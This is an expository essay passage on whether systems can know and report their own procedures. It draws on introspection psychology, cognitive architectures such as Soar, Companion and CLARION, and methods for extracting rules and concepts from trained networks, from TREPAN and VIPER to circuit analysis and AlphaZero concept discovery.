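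Randall Davis, who favoured reasoning from models of devices, also doubted that compilation could cover enough cases. He argued in 1989 that compiling rules for diagnosis means working out every possible diagnosis in advance, which is feasible only for trivial devices. A machine with 40 parts, each either working or broken, has more than a trillion possible combinations of faults. *In Defense of Compilation* (Keller, 1990) replied that a program can compile the cases it expects and use the original model for the rest. For the 40-part machine, a program could store the 820 cases in which one or two parts are broken (40 single faults and 780 pairs) and reason from the model when none of them fits.

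Keller defends compilation well, but he gives up the idea that a system can always do without the model, since the system he describes needs access to it while running. He also notes that some kinds of compilation change the content of the knowledge, for example by replacing a temperature reading with "hot" or "not hot". The original model then no longer describes exactly what the compiled system does, so the designer also needs a record of the change.

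### Systems that keep learning

A designer's statement describes a system as she designed it, and may not cover what the system learns later. Suppose a chain of garages installs a diagnostic program that adjusts its rules after every repair. After a year, the copy in a seaside town tends to diagnose corroded connections, while the copy in a desert town tends to diagnose clogged filters. The designer's wiring diagrams are still true of the cars, but she has no statement of how either copy now makes a diagnosis. Someone who knows what each copy has learned must redo the work of keeping statements and program consistent for that copy.

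The designer knows how the program learns. With a complete record of one garage's repairs, she could rerun the learning procedure and reproduce that garage's rules, but the copy may be no easier to read than the original. If the garage threw away its records, she can't even make the copy.

Designers can protect some statements by limiting what the system can learn. A lift could learn which floor to wait on in the mornings while its door circuit stays fixed, and the proof about the motor would still hold. This is much harder in a network where further training can change any weight. An engineer can add a separate fixed check on the network's outputs, but a proof about that check covers only what it blocks.

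Engineers who train a spam filter entirely from data can state in advance only that it should block spam and let everything else through. The filter may do something different. Rosenschein and Kaelbling's approach works when a person understands the machine well enough to prove what its states correspond to, but nobody understands most trained networks that well.

### Which demands fail

Because of the regress, we can't require a system to consult a statement before everything it does. Because of the size argument, we can't promise a short, exact statement of every rule a system might learn, whatever language we choose. The lift, Brooks's robots and MDX all count against requiring the working system to hold the statements itself, as long as its designer has them, the system stays within its intended scope, and it doesn't go on learning.

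None of these arguments refutes the weakest form of the universal requirement, which allows the statement to be any length and to be held by anyone. A council inspector could meet it by keeping the list of 352,716 groups on file.

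## Meta-reasoning without access to one's own procedures

A driver who has begun to grind her gears has no list to consult, as a council inspector might. Her instructor's steps are years out of date, and she can't read the skill that replaced them. She can still do something about the grinding. She hears it, so she knows something is wrong. She may also remember that it happened twice today, both times as she changed down on a hill, and guess that she lets the clutch up too early when the car is slow.

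Meta-reasoning could use three kinds of information: the rules that produce the behaviour, a record of what happened when the system used them, and signals of success or failure. The driver has only the last two. If those two are usually enough, a system can do much of its own maintenance without a declarative version of its rules. People seem to manage roughly this way, although psychologists disagree about how much people can observe of their own procedures.

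### Learning without remembering

In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire gave amnesic patients practice at reading words in mirror-reversed print. The patients improved as fast as people with normal memory and kept the skill for at least three months, even though they remembered the practice poorly. Cohen and Squire concluded that amnesia spares procedural knowledge and damages declarative knowledge.

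*The problem with amnesia* (1985) criticised the field for equating amnesia with Korsakoff's disease, a brain disorder associated with heavy drinking. Encephalitis, head injuries, surgery and electroconvulsive therapy can also cause amnesia, and patients differ in how far back their memory loss extends. A result from one kind of patient might not apply to the others.

For motor skills, later studies largely answer this criticism. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 amnesic patients, 15 with damage to the inner part of the temporal lobes and 13 with damage to the basal forebrain, and 66 people without amnesia on rotor pursuit, in which a person tries to keep a stylus on a moving target. All 28 patients learned the task normally. In *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease*, Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) had patients trace a pattern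 they could see only in a mirror. Those with Alzheimer's disease and those with global amnesia learned as well as the comparison group, and did equally well when they switched to a different pattern, though they remembered little of the training. H.M., one of the patients with amnesia, still had the skill a year later.

These patients show that people can learn a skill without remembering the training, but not that such people are unable to describe the skill. Schacter (1983), in *Amnesia Observed*, followed one amnesic patient through two rounds of golf. The man had great difficulty finding his tee shots and remembering how many strokes he had taken, but he still had the skill and knew a great deal about golf in general.

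The golfer's case also suggests that the record helps a learner decide what to improve. If a coach had told him after the round to work on his weakest shots, he would have had little basis for choosing them, because he couldn't recall which holes had gone badly.

### What experts remember of a putt

In a 2001 study, Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked novice and expert golfers to write down what they remembered of the last putt in a series. The novices reported about two more steps in the mechanics of the stroke, such as positioning their hands, than the experts did. Beilock and Carr concluded that practice had put the experts' skill into a procedural form that runs without step-by-step attention.

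In a follow-up, *Expertise, attention, and memory in sensorimotor skill execution*, golfers putted while listening for a target word in a series. Experienced golfers putted as accurately as they did without the second task, and they later recognised more of the words than novices did. They apparently had attention to spare because they weren't using it on the putt. This could also explain why experts remember so little of a putt. They may be able to observe some of the steps but have no reason to while the putts are going well.

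Critics have questioned whether an account written after a putt accurately reflects what the golfer was thinking during it. An expert might also leave out the position of her hands because it was the same as always, and researchers can't tell from a list of steps whether she did this or forgot. The evidence comes from a motor skill, and Barr (2024) noted that nobody had tested the hypothesis in a cognitive skill such as chess.

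Attending to a practised skill may also impair it. In Beilock and Carr's later experiments, people trained in putting got worse under pressure unless their training had made them self-conscious. Practising while doing a second task did not protect them. This fits the theory that pressure makes people monitor steps that run better unmonitored, and that people used to watching themselves are less affected. *Overthinking skilled motor performance* (2008) reported that describing a putt in words impaired the more skilled golfers but not the less skilled ones. The researchers proposed that declarative and procedural memory compete, which would mean that reporting on a skill sometimes impairs it, whereas printing a program's source code doesn't affect the program.

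### Explaining a choice

Psychologists have also asked people to explain their own decisions when an experimenter had reason to know the cause. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*, describe a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. A similar survey of 378 people, with four different nightgowns, also found a bias toward the one on the right.

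In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to influence their answers to later questions. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

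When asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the word pairs had probably influenced them. To test whether this reflected real awareness, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by an estimate of the number who were actually influenced. If the pairs led 10 extra students to say "Tide" and 20 students reported an influence, the ratio would be 200%. The ratios for the eight target words ranged from 0, where nobody noticed a real influence, to 244%, where far more students reported an influence than had probably experienced one.

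An older experiment by Norman Maier suggests where such explanations come from. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together in several ways. Most people missed one solution, which was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. After several minutes, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and people typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third of them eventually said that his hint had helped. Maier also showed some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. They seem to have picked a plausible cause, as an onlooker might, and the people who correctly named the swinging cord may have done the same.

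Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results are a poor estimate of how often people are wrong in general. But they were bad at predicting which influences would matter, and did no better than the people they studied. They originally wanted to test whether the smell of the garments affected people's choices, and found the effect of position by accident.

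Critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of a related experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows found clear evidence that people had some access to their mental processes. These critics thought it would be more useful to study when people have access than to argue about whether they have any.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a different objection to the stocking experiment: it tests whether shoppers know a cause of their decision, the position of the stockings, rather than whether they know their decision process. A shopper might accurately report that she compared the pairs and liked the last one best, without knowing why it seemed best. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it is little help to someone who wants to correct the shopper's bias and so needs to know its cause.

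It would also be hard for any one shopper to discover the cause. She made only one choice, and some shoppers would have chosen the right-hand pair even without a bias. The bias became visible only when the experimenters compared dozens of choices. They had a better record than the shoppers did, not a view inside anyone's head, so a shopper who recorded a hundred such choices might have found the bias herself.

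Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that the 1977 article was famous but no research programme was continuing its experiments. They revived the question with a method called choice blindness. A person chooses the more attractive of two photographed faces, the experimenter secretly swaps the photographs, and the person then explains why he chose the face in front of him. Many people don't notice the swap and give reasons for a choice they did not make. At least some of these reasons refer to features that only the rejected face had, which avoids some of the dispute over what caused the original choice.

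A self-report can therefore be sincere and fluent without being faithful. In their 2004 review *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn argue that much of the mind, including the processes behind perception and motor learning, is closed to introspection, and that this is often the main obstacle to self-knowledge, rather than people hiding unpleasant truths from themselves.

### Skills that children redescribe

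The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith thought that people can learn to put into words some of what they could previously only do. On her account, a child first masters a task using knowledge that works only within the procedure for that task. The child's mind then redescribes that knowledge in a form that other processes can use, and later in a form that the child can put into words. Karmiloff-Smith called this *representational redescription*. Redescription happens after the child succeeds at the task, so failure can't be the only thing that prompts it.

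In one of Karmiloff-Smith's examples, children tried to balance blocks on a narrow support, and some of the blocks had a hidden weight at one end. Children of four or five tended to balance them by feel, moving each block until it stopped tipping. Children of six or seven often put every block down at its midpoint, and when a weighted block fell off they declared it impossible to balance. Older children succeeded again. She argued that the middle group had turned their earlier successes into a theory that things balance in the middle, and trusted it over what they could feel.

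If this is right, people can produce a declarative counterpart to a skill without starting from a declarative statement of it. But the first version may be wrong, and a child who acts on it may do worse than one who has no theory. The differences between age groups could have other explanations, since older children also differ from younger ones in patience, strength and schooling. The comparison also doesn't show how redescription works. A child could form the theory by inspecting her own procedure, or by watching her hands and noticing where most blocks balance.

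### An architecture that cannot read its own rules

The Common Model of Cognition is a general design for human-like minds, based on what ACT-R, Soar and similar architectures share. It includes a working memory, which holds the system's current goals and its picture of the situation, and separate long-term memories for procedures and facts. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) describes what the design would need to reason about itself.

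Laird and colleagues propose a system that reasons about itself with the same rules and working memory that it uses for everything else. They reject adding a separate module that monitors the rest of the system and can examine its procedures. Their system cannot examine the contents of its long-term memories, and they accept that this rules out complete self-knowledge. The restriction lets the memories work efficiently and in a way that fits models of memory in the brain.

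The restriction follows from how such systems use rules. *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, 1989) explains that each rule in Soar responds when its conditions match the contents of working memory. Soar therefore can't list its rules about fire and can only detect their effects when working memory contains a description of a fire. At the time, Soar stored all its long-term knowledge as rules, including knowledge of its own past. Rosenbloom and colleagues judged this adequate for procedures but still had significant questions about how Soar could remember events and facts. Later versions added a separate memory for each.

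ACT-R and Soar also maintain numbers that affect their behaviour, such as the activation of a fact. Laird describes a "wall" between these numbers and the knowledge the system can reason with. A rule can't test how active a fact is. The system can only estimate this indirectly, for example from how long the fact took to retrieve. The driver does something similar when she concludes from a long pause that she doesn't know a street name very well.

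Laird and colleagues propose to give the system three other sources of information:

- *Process-state signals* from each module, which report whether an action succeeded, how confident the module is in a result, or that a fact seems familiar although the system can't retrieve it.
- *Episodic memory*, a record of past contents of working memory that the system can bring back and study.
- *Hypothetical states*, which are imagined situations that the system's ordinary rules can work on, marked so that it doesn't confuse them with the real one.

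They illustrate the signals with Wordle, a game in which the player guesses a five-letter word. The system generates "tripe" as a candidate, and a signal indicates that the word is uncommon. A search of its past games for "tripe" finds nothing, but another signal indicates that the word is very familiar. The system infers that an uncommon word is probably familiar because it was a previous answer, so it tries another word. It has learned something about its own memory without reading that memory. The conclusion is only a guess, since the word might also be familiar because the system had recently helped somebody cook tripe.

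Their example of episodic memory and hypothetical states is a one-armed robot whose task is to put leftovers in a refrigerator. For each item it opens the door, fetches the item, puts it inside and closes the door. With three items, it opens the door three times and closes it three times. The robot improves as follows:

1. An instructor tells the robot that it needs to do better.
2. The robot retrieves the sequence of events from episodic memory.
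3. It finds that it keeps returning to exactly the same situation, because it closes the door at the end of one item and immediately opens it for the next.
4. It imagines having just stored an item while others remain on the counter, and blocks the action of closing the door.
5. Its ordinary learning mechanism turns this into a rule, so that it leaves the door open in similar situations in future.

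The robot now needs to open and close the door only once to store three items. It learned a new rule that overrides one step of the old procedure for storing an item in some situations, without reading or editing that procedure.

The robot did not find the problem until the instructor complained. Every action had succeeded and all the food was in the refrigerator, so the process-state signals would have contained nothing unusual. Laird and colleagues intend people to play this role, and count them among the ways a system can learn about its own thinking. But signals of success and failure can therefore miss a fault that wastes effort without making any single action fail.

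The record may also omit the information the system needs most. Soar's episodic memory doesn't record substates, so a Soar robot could review what it did with the door but not the substate reasoning that had once led it to close the door each time. The refrigerator and Wordle examples illustrate a framework, and Laird and colleagues don't report an experiment comparing this kind of robot with one that can read its own rules.

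### Statements with a recorded origin

Companion, an architecture developed at Northwestern University, takes nearly the opposite approach. Nakos and Forbus, in *Towards knowledge autonomy in the Companion cognitive architecture*, contrast it with Soar, which prioritizes procedures and skill learning. Companion starts with more than 700,000 facts and 3,000 rules of general knowledge, written as logical statements. Its plans are statements in the same store, so in principle it can look up a step in a plan the same way it looks up whether cats are mammals.

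A system needs more than the ability to read a statement to decide whether to believe it. Companion therefore tags the facts it stores with a *provenance event*, which records where they came from and when. Suppose a Companion answers questions about a university department, and one night it copies three facts from the events page: there is a talk on Tuesday and a seminar on Friday, and room 12 is on the second floor. A building information file also contains the fact about room 12. The next night, the page lists the Tuesday talk and a new workshop, but not the seminar or the room.

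Companion withdraws the old provenance event and checks what still supports each fact. The talk stays because the new version of the page includes it, and the fact about room 12 stays because the building file supports it. The seminar has no support left, so Companion deletes it. Without provenance records, Companion would have to keep an out-of-date seminar or risk deleting a fact that another source had supplied.

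Companion can also record chains of sources, such as a file that reports what a user said, and withdraw a fact if any link turns out to be unreliable. This matters more as the system collects knowledge for itself. One version extracted 976 facts from 2,679 simple encyclopedia articles, and 71.4% of its extractions were correct. At that rate, about 280 would be wrong. If one of them leads to a bad answer, Companion can trace it to the articles and treat the other facts from them with more caution, although Nakos and Forbus describe an automatic measure of trust as future work.

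The provenance system records when Companion stores a fact but not when it deletes one, so it can't by itself reconstruct how the store changed over time. It also records the source of a statement, but a maintainer can't always learn the reason behind the statement from its source. If somebody entered the rule about lime and sulphuric acid, the provenance event would record the file and the date, but not that the crew wanted to remove the product from the water.

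Companion doesn't hold all its knowledge in a flexible declarative form either. Searching the general store is too slow for some purposes, so Companion's programmers wrote special code for certain kinds of fact, including provenance. That code is much faster, but answers only the kinds of question they allowed for. And the system that read the encyclopedia used a neural network to filter out implausible facts. Companion can look up which article a fact came from, but the network's weights don't give it a statement of why the fact seemed plausible.

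### Rules from a trained network

CLARION, an architecture by Ron Sun and colleagues, has two levels. The lower level is a neural network that learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward, and the upper level contains explicit rules. In ACT-R, practice usually turns statements into procedures, but CLARION can also learn a skill first and then form explicit rules from it. Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1998), in *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning*, called this bottom-up learning.

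One test of CLARION is a simulated minefield, which it has to cross using only instrument readings. Suppose the instruments show a mine close by on the left, the target ahead and a half-full fuel tank. CLARION's network turns right, and this works. If CLARION has no rule for the situation, it creates one that pairs these readings with turning right. If turning right also works with other amounts of fuel, CLARION can drop the condition about fuel. If the broader rule later leads CLARION into a second mine on the right, it narrows the rule again.

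This process uses the situation, the action that the network favoured and how well that action turned out, and never translates the network's weights into a statement. So CLARION, too, builds its explicit knowledge from a record and signals of success. Unlike the refrigerator robot's method, it produces rules in a form that other processes can use, and it creates them after successes, without waiting for a complaint. In this respect it resembles Karmiloff-Smith's children.

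The resulting rules describe the network only approximately, and they may stop matching it as it continues to learn. CLARION combines the outputs of both levels to select an action, so the rules also influence behaviour. An inspector who reads only the rules would miss the network's contribution.

In their fuller 2001 account, Sun, Merrill and Peterson compared the model with people learning the same task and reported some similarity in several respects. This shows that a system can acquire a skill first and extract useful rules from it afterwards, and that its learning then looks somewhat like ours. It doesn't establish that people learn the same way, because a different mechanism might produce similar learning curves.

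Researchers have also used the two levels to explain why putting a skill into words sometimes helps people learn it. A rule extracted from a few successes can apply at once to a new minefield, while the network may need many more attempts. The skilled golfers who putted worse after describing their stroke, however, already had a reliable procedure, so a rough verbal version added little and could interfere with it. One model based on CLARION similarly explains poor performance under pressure by proposing that anxiety disrupts the balance between the two levels.

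### Faults that haven't happened yet

The driver has never skidded on ice, so she has no record or signal to show whether her foot would go to the brake, and she can't tell by introspection. The refrigerator robot would have the same difficulty with its new rule. Suppose it puts away a salad and comes to a pot of soup that is still too hot for the refrigerator. Its instructions are to wait half an hour, and because there is another item to store, it leaves the door open while it waits. The robot can retrieve the episode, identify the open door as the cause and learn an exception, as it did before, but only after the milk has become warm and somebody has noticed.

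The robot can use hypothetical states to predict what its rules will do. If it imagines the hot soup in advance, it will find that its rules leave the door open. The driver can try this too, but she may picture herself steering calmly and then brake when it really happens. The robot's prediction is more reliable because the same rules run in its imagination and in the kitchen. It still has to think of the soup and know that milk gets warm when the door is open, and it learns only about the cases it imagines.

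A person or program that could read the rule wouldn't have to think of soup to see what the rule omits. Its only conditions are that the robot has just stored an item and that others remain, so it doesn't limit how long the door can stay open. The reader could notice this before the robot met a case where it mattered, but would still have to check the robot's other rules, since one of them might close any door that has been open for a minute.

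It may be reasonable to correct a kitchen robot only after it makes a mistake, because spoiled milk does little harm and somebody will soon notice it. The same policy would be unacceptable for the program that calculates doses of digitalis, because a patient could die before the program had any failure to learn from. Its designers can test it on many simulated patients, but to know whether any combination of conditions leads to a dangerous dose, they need to be able to examine the rules.

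## Extracting rules and concepts from trained networks

If training had produced the digitalis program, its designers would have no rules to examine, and would have to extract some from the network. Researchers have worked on this since at least the late 1980s. Some methods use only the network's outputs, and others analyze its internal computation.

### Fitting a tree to a network's answers

A program called TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1996) described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, fits a decision tree to a trained network. Most programs that learn trees have only a fixed set of examples, so they run short near the bottom of the tree, where few examples reach each branch. TREPAN can make up as many new examples as it needs, because the network will supply an answer for each. For a network that predicts heart disease, it works as follows:

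1. Run the network on every patient in the training data, and replace the patient's real diagnosis with the network's answer.
2. Start with a tree that has one leaf and gives every patient the same answer.
3. Find the leaf where another question could do most to improve agreement with the network.
4. Collect at least 1,000 patients who would reach that leaf, inventing some if there aren't enough real ones, and run the network on the invented patients.
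5. Choose the question that best separates the patients for whom the network predicts disease from the rest, and split the leaf.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the tree has 15 questions or each leaf almost certainly covers only one answer.

A question can take the form "are at least two of these three things true?" The council's voting rule, which took 352,716 groups to write as an OR of ANDs, could be written as the single question "are at least 11 of these 21 things true?"

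Researchers call a simple model fitted to a network's answers a *surrogate*. On the heart data, TREPAN's surrogate, a decision tree, agreed with the network for 94.1% of patients held back for testing, so it disagreed for about 18 of the 303. This rate of agreement, called fidelity, ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% on three other problems. Craven and Shavlik judged how easy the trees were to understand by counting the questions and symbols in them, not by testing readers.

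The invented patients may be unrealistic because TREPAN chooses each value separately, according to how common that value is in the training data. It could give a 30-year-old the test results of someone much older. Part of the tree may then describe how the network responds to combinations of values that real patients don't have.

### What high agreement can hide

Suppose a hospital's neural network checks a million prescriptions and blocks 500 as dangerous overdoses. An analyst's decision tree with 99% fidelity to the network would disagree with it on 10,000 prescriptions, which could include all 500 overdoses. Even a tree with no questions, which approves everything, would agree with the network on 999,500 prescriptions, a fidelity of 99.95%.

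TREPAN would tend to leave such cases until last. It scores each leaf by the formula

score = share of cases that reach the leaf × share of those on which tree and network disagree

and splits the leaf with the highest score. If 40% of prescriptions reach one leaf and the tree is wrong about 5% of them, the score is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. If the 500 overdoses reach another leaf and the tree is wrong about all of them, the score is 0.0005 × 1 = 0.0005. TREPAN would work on the first leaf, and might reach its limit of 15 questions before it got to the overdoses. This is a sensible way to raise overall fidelity, but the formula takes no account of how much harm a disagreement could do.

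The analyst can report fidelity separately for the prescriptions that the network blocks. The tree that approves everything would then score 0 out of 500. But she needs enough blocked prescriptions to test. If the tree and the network agree on all 300 in a random sample, she can be about 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 1% of overdoses like those in her records. To find 300, she would have to run the network on about 600,000 ordinary prescriptions.

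More testing of this kind might not show whether the tree is faithful. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Its vendor keeps its workings secret, so the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores. The formula used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history.

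Rudin objects that ProPublica's formula was linear and COMPAS seems not to be. A linear formula treats each extra year of age as having the same effect, so if COMPAS doesn't, the formula will get scores wrong at some ages. Because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, including race in the formula could reduce these errors even if COMPAS doesn't use race. ProPublica therefore needed other evidence to find out which inputs COMPAS uses, though this doesn't show that COMPAS treats people fairly.

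### Running the tree instead of the network

A hospital could avoid the question of faithfulness by retiring the network and using the tree to check prescriptions instead. An inspector who read the tree would then be reading the system that runs. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) took this approach in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* with networks that play games and control simulated machines.

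Their method, VIPER, first records what the network does in each situation as it plays, and fits a tree to the record. The tree then plays until, sooner or later, it makes a mistake that the network wouldn't have made and ends up in situations that aren't in the record, such as having its paddle far from the ball. VIPER adds what the network would have done in those situations to the record and fits a new tree. It repeats this many times and keeps the tree that plays best.

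VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a bad move would lose a lot of reward. Bastani and colleagues proved that a tree can agree with the network almost everywhere and still earn nothing, using an example like this one. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a long corridor, and the network sends it 99 steps to the left and then down a staircase to a large reward. A tree that always goes left makes the same choice as the network 99 times out of 100, but it passes the staircase, reaches a dead end and collects nothing. A tree that always goes right disagrees with the network at every one of those steps, but reaches a reward almost as large at the other end.

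On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score. An earlier method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. The network works from images of the screen, while the tree uses seven numbers that describe the ball and the paddle. Somebody had to choose those numbers and write a program to extract them. Without them, the tree would have tested pixels.

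The researchers also made a simplified Pong whose physics they knew exactly, so they could prove things about it. VIPER's tree had 31 nodes and never lost in testing, but a logic program found a way for it to lose: when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers read the relevant part of the tree, added one question at the top to handle this case, and proved that the new tree never loses.

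The tree's readable form made it possible to find a fault that testing had missed. But the fault was in the tree; the original network handled that ball correctly, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the network had other faults. A hospital that kept running its network and only filed the tree for inspectors would gain nothing from a proof about the tree.

Some skills don't fit in a small tree. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and earned about 96% of the network's reward. A verification program may be able to handle a tree that size, but hardly anyone would read it. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees can be larger than necessary, so better search would find smaller ones in some cases. In other cases, there may be no tree of a usable size that comes close to the network, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs*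 (2021) warns that the extracted tree then performs poorly.

### Features and circuits

Researchers can look inside a network to find out what causes its output. A common method highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. Rudin gives an example in which the highlighted areas of a dog picture are nearly the same whether they are meant to explain why it might be a husky or why it might be a flute. The highlighting shows where the relevant pixels are, but not what the network does with them.

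Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain the computation itself. This is hard partly because a single neuron seldom has only one meaning. Suppose French text raises the activity of neurons 1 and 2, while legal text raises neuron 1 and lowers neuron 2. Neuron 1 alone isn't enough to tell French text from legal text, but the two neurons together are. Researchers call a meaningful pattern of activity a *feature*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes how to find features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that researchers train to rebuild the first network's activity from a large set of patterns, using only a few at a time. A person or another program looks at the texts that activate each pattern and labels it. The label is a guess from examples and could be wrong in the same way as a surrogate.

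*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a *circuit* as a set of features and other components that, together with the connections between them, are enough to produce a particular behaviour. A standard test case is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". To find the components responsible, researchers run the model on this sentence and save the activity of every component. They then run it on a version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the answer becomes "John", but replace one component's activity with what they saved from the first run. If the answer changes back to "Mary", that component carries information that helps determine the answer.

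This procedure, called *activation patching*, tests causes experimentally, which fitting a tree does not. It can show that a component matters even when two explanations predict the same answers. ProPublica could have settled its question similarly if it had been able to change a defendant's race inside COMPAS without changing anything else.

Results of this kind are encouraging for narrow tasks. Researchers have found that a small fraction of a model's connections can be enough to produce one behaviour, and that some circuits recur in different models. One recurring circuit completes repeated phrases. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, the model continues with "Lovelace".

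But a circuit may apply to fewer sentences than its name implies. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced circuits separately for different versions of the sentence about Mary and John. In GPT-2, an older language model, the circuit depended heavily on the order of the two names. In Pythia, another small model, minor rewording changed it. An analyst who studied only sentences beginning "When Mary and John" could therefore be wrong about how GPT-2 handles "When John and Mary", even though we would consider both the same task.

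Circuits can also be too dense to read. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to neurons that have several meanings, and builds circuits from sparse-autoencoder features instead. Its statistical method for finding connections penalizes each one, so weak connections drop out. Like TREPAN's limit of 15 questions, the penalty makes the result easier to read, but in both cases somebody has to check whether anything important was left out.

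All this makes it hard to say what fraction of a large model's behaviour researchers can explain. Calculating one would require a list of everything the model can do, and a rule for whether the two orders of Mary and John count as one item or two. Nobody has such a list. The 2026 studies still explain particular behaviours on particular kinds of text. An inspector can use them to check a suspicion about one behaviour, but failing to find a circuit for a fault doesn't show that the model is free of it.

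### From a network to a program

Some small networks can be turned into readable programs automatically. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that starts with examples of a task and ends with a short Python program. The networks are *recurrent*, meaning they read a list one item at a time and carry some numbers from each step to the next.

One task was to add two binary numbers. MIPS looked for the smallest network that could do this perfectly, then collected the numbers that the network carried forward over many thousands of steps. When plotted as points, these numbers fell into four tight clusters, which represented the four combinations of two binary values, the digit to write down and whether to carry a 1. MIPS then searched for the simplest formulas that compute each step from the previous one, and put them into a program. The program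 adds the way children learn at school, but in binary. With some work by hand, the researchers proved that it correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones that were never in the tests.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had first discarded every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so MIPS could convert 52% of the successful networks. All of these networks were tiny by current standards. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 tasks when given only examples of each, and failed on 13 that MIPS solved.

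One of the tasks MIPS failed on was reporting whether 0 or 1 had appeared more often in a list. This is the council's majority rule, which can be stated in a few words. MIPS assumes that a network carries forward a limited number of distinct values, but the networks trained on this task used a continuous quantity. So a method can fail to extract a rule from a network even when the rule is short and the researchers already know it.

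Another task shows that exact translations of a network can differ greatly in readability. A network had learned to add up the last five numbers in a list. When MIPS translated it without simplifying it first, the resulting program was full of lines such as "next_a = -b+c+190", and its final answer was 483 minus one of the variables. After simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them. Both programs give the right answers, but few people would guess from the first that it adds anything. Much of what makes a network's weights hard to read may likewise come from an arbitrary arrangement of the computation, since training starts from random numbers and the same computation can be arranged in many ways. It is unknown how much simplification could improve the readability of a large model.

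### Chess knowledge without a description

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that many human chess concepts correspond to patterns of activity in its network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). To find such a pattern, researchers have to start with a concept they already know. AlphaZero plays better than any person, so it may also have concepts that no one has a word for.

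Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for these. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and searched for a list of numbers v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

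v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step

Here z⁺ is the network's activity in the preferred continuation and z⁻ its activity in a worse one. Multiplying v by the activity entry by entry and summing gives a score for how strongly a position shows the pattern. If the score is consistently higher in the preferred continuation, v may represent a goal of AlphaZero's plan. For plans that avoid something, they looked for a lower score instead.

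To select the useful patterns, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions where a pattern applied, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the patterns. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining patterns because human games could account for them as well as AlphaZero's games could.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each received unlabeled puzzles for three or four concepts. They tried to solve the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

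| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The new puzzles may have been easier, and the grandmasters may have learned to expect strange moves. The earlier version of AlphaZero improved less when it studied random positions instead, which suggests that the choice of positions matters, but there was no such comparison for the grandmasters.

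In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a good square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to a square where it provokes Black to advance a pawn, then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the protection of Black's king, which makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen several moves later. We can follow the reason for this move, but another puzzle for the same concept involves different pieces and a different sacrifice. The researchers' method doesn't produce a written description of the concept, and they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

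If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them from examples, much as the driver learned to change gear by practising. The knowledge went from one compiled form to another without anyone stating it. Learning this way is useful to a chess player who wants to win, but it would be much less useful to an inspector, who could recognise some moves that fit the concept but couldn't say when AlphaZero will apply it. The list of numbers v is more helpful to a program, which can use it to search millions of positions for further examples.

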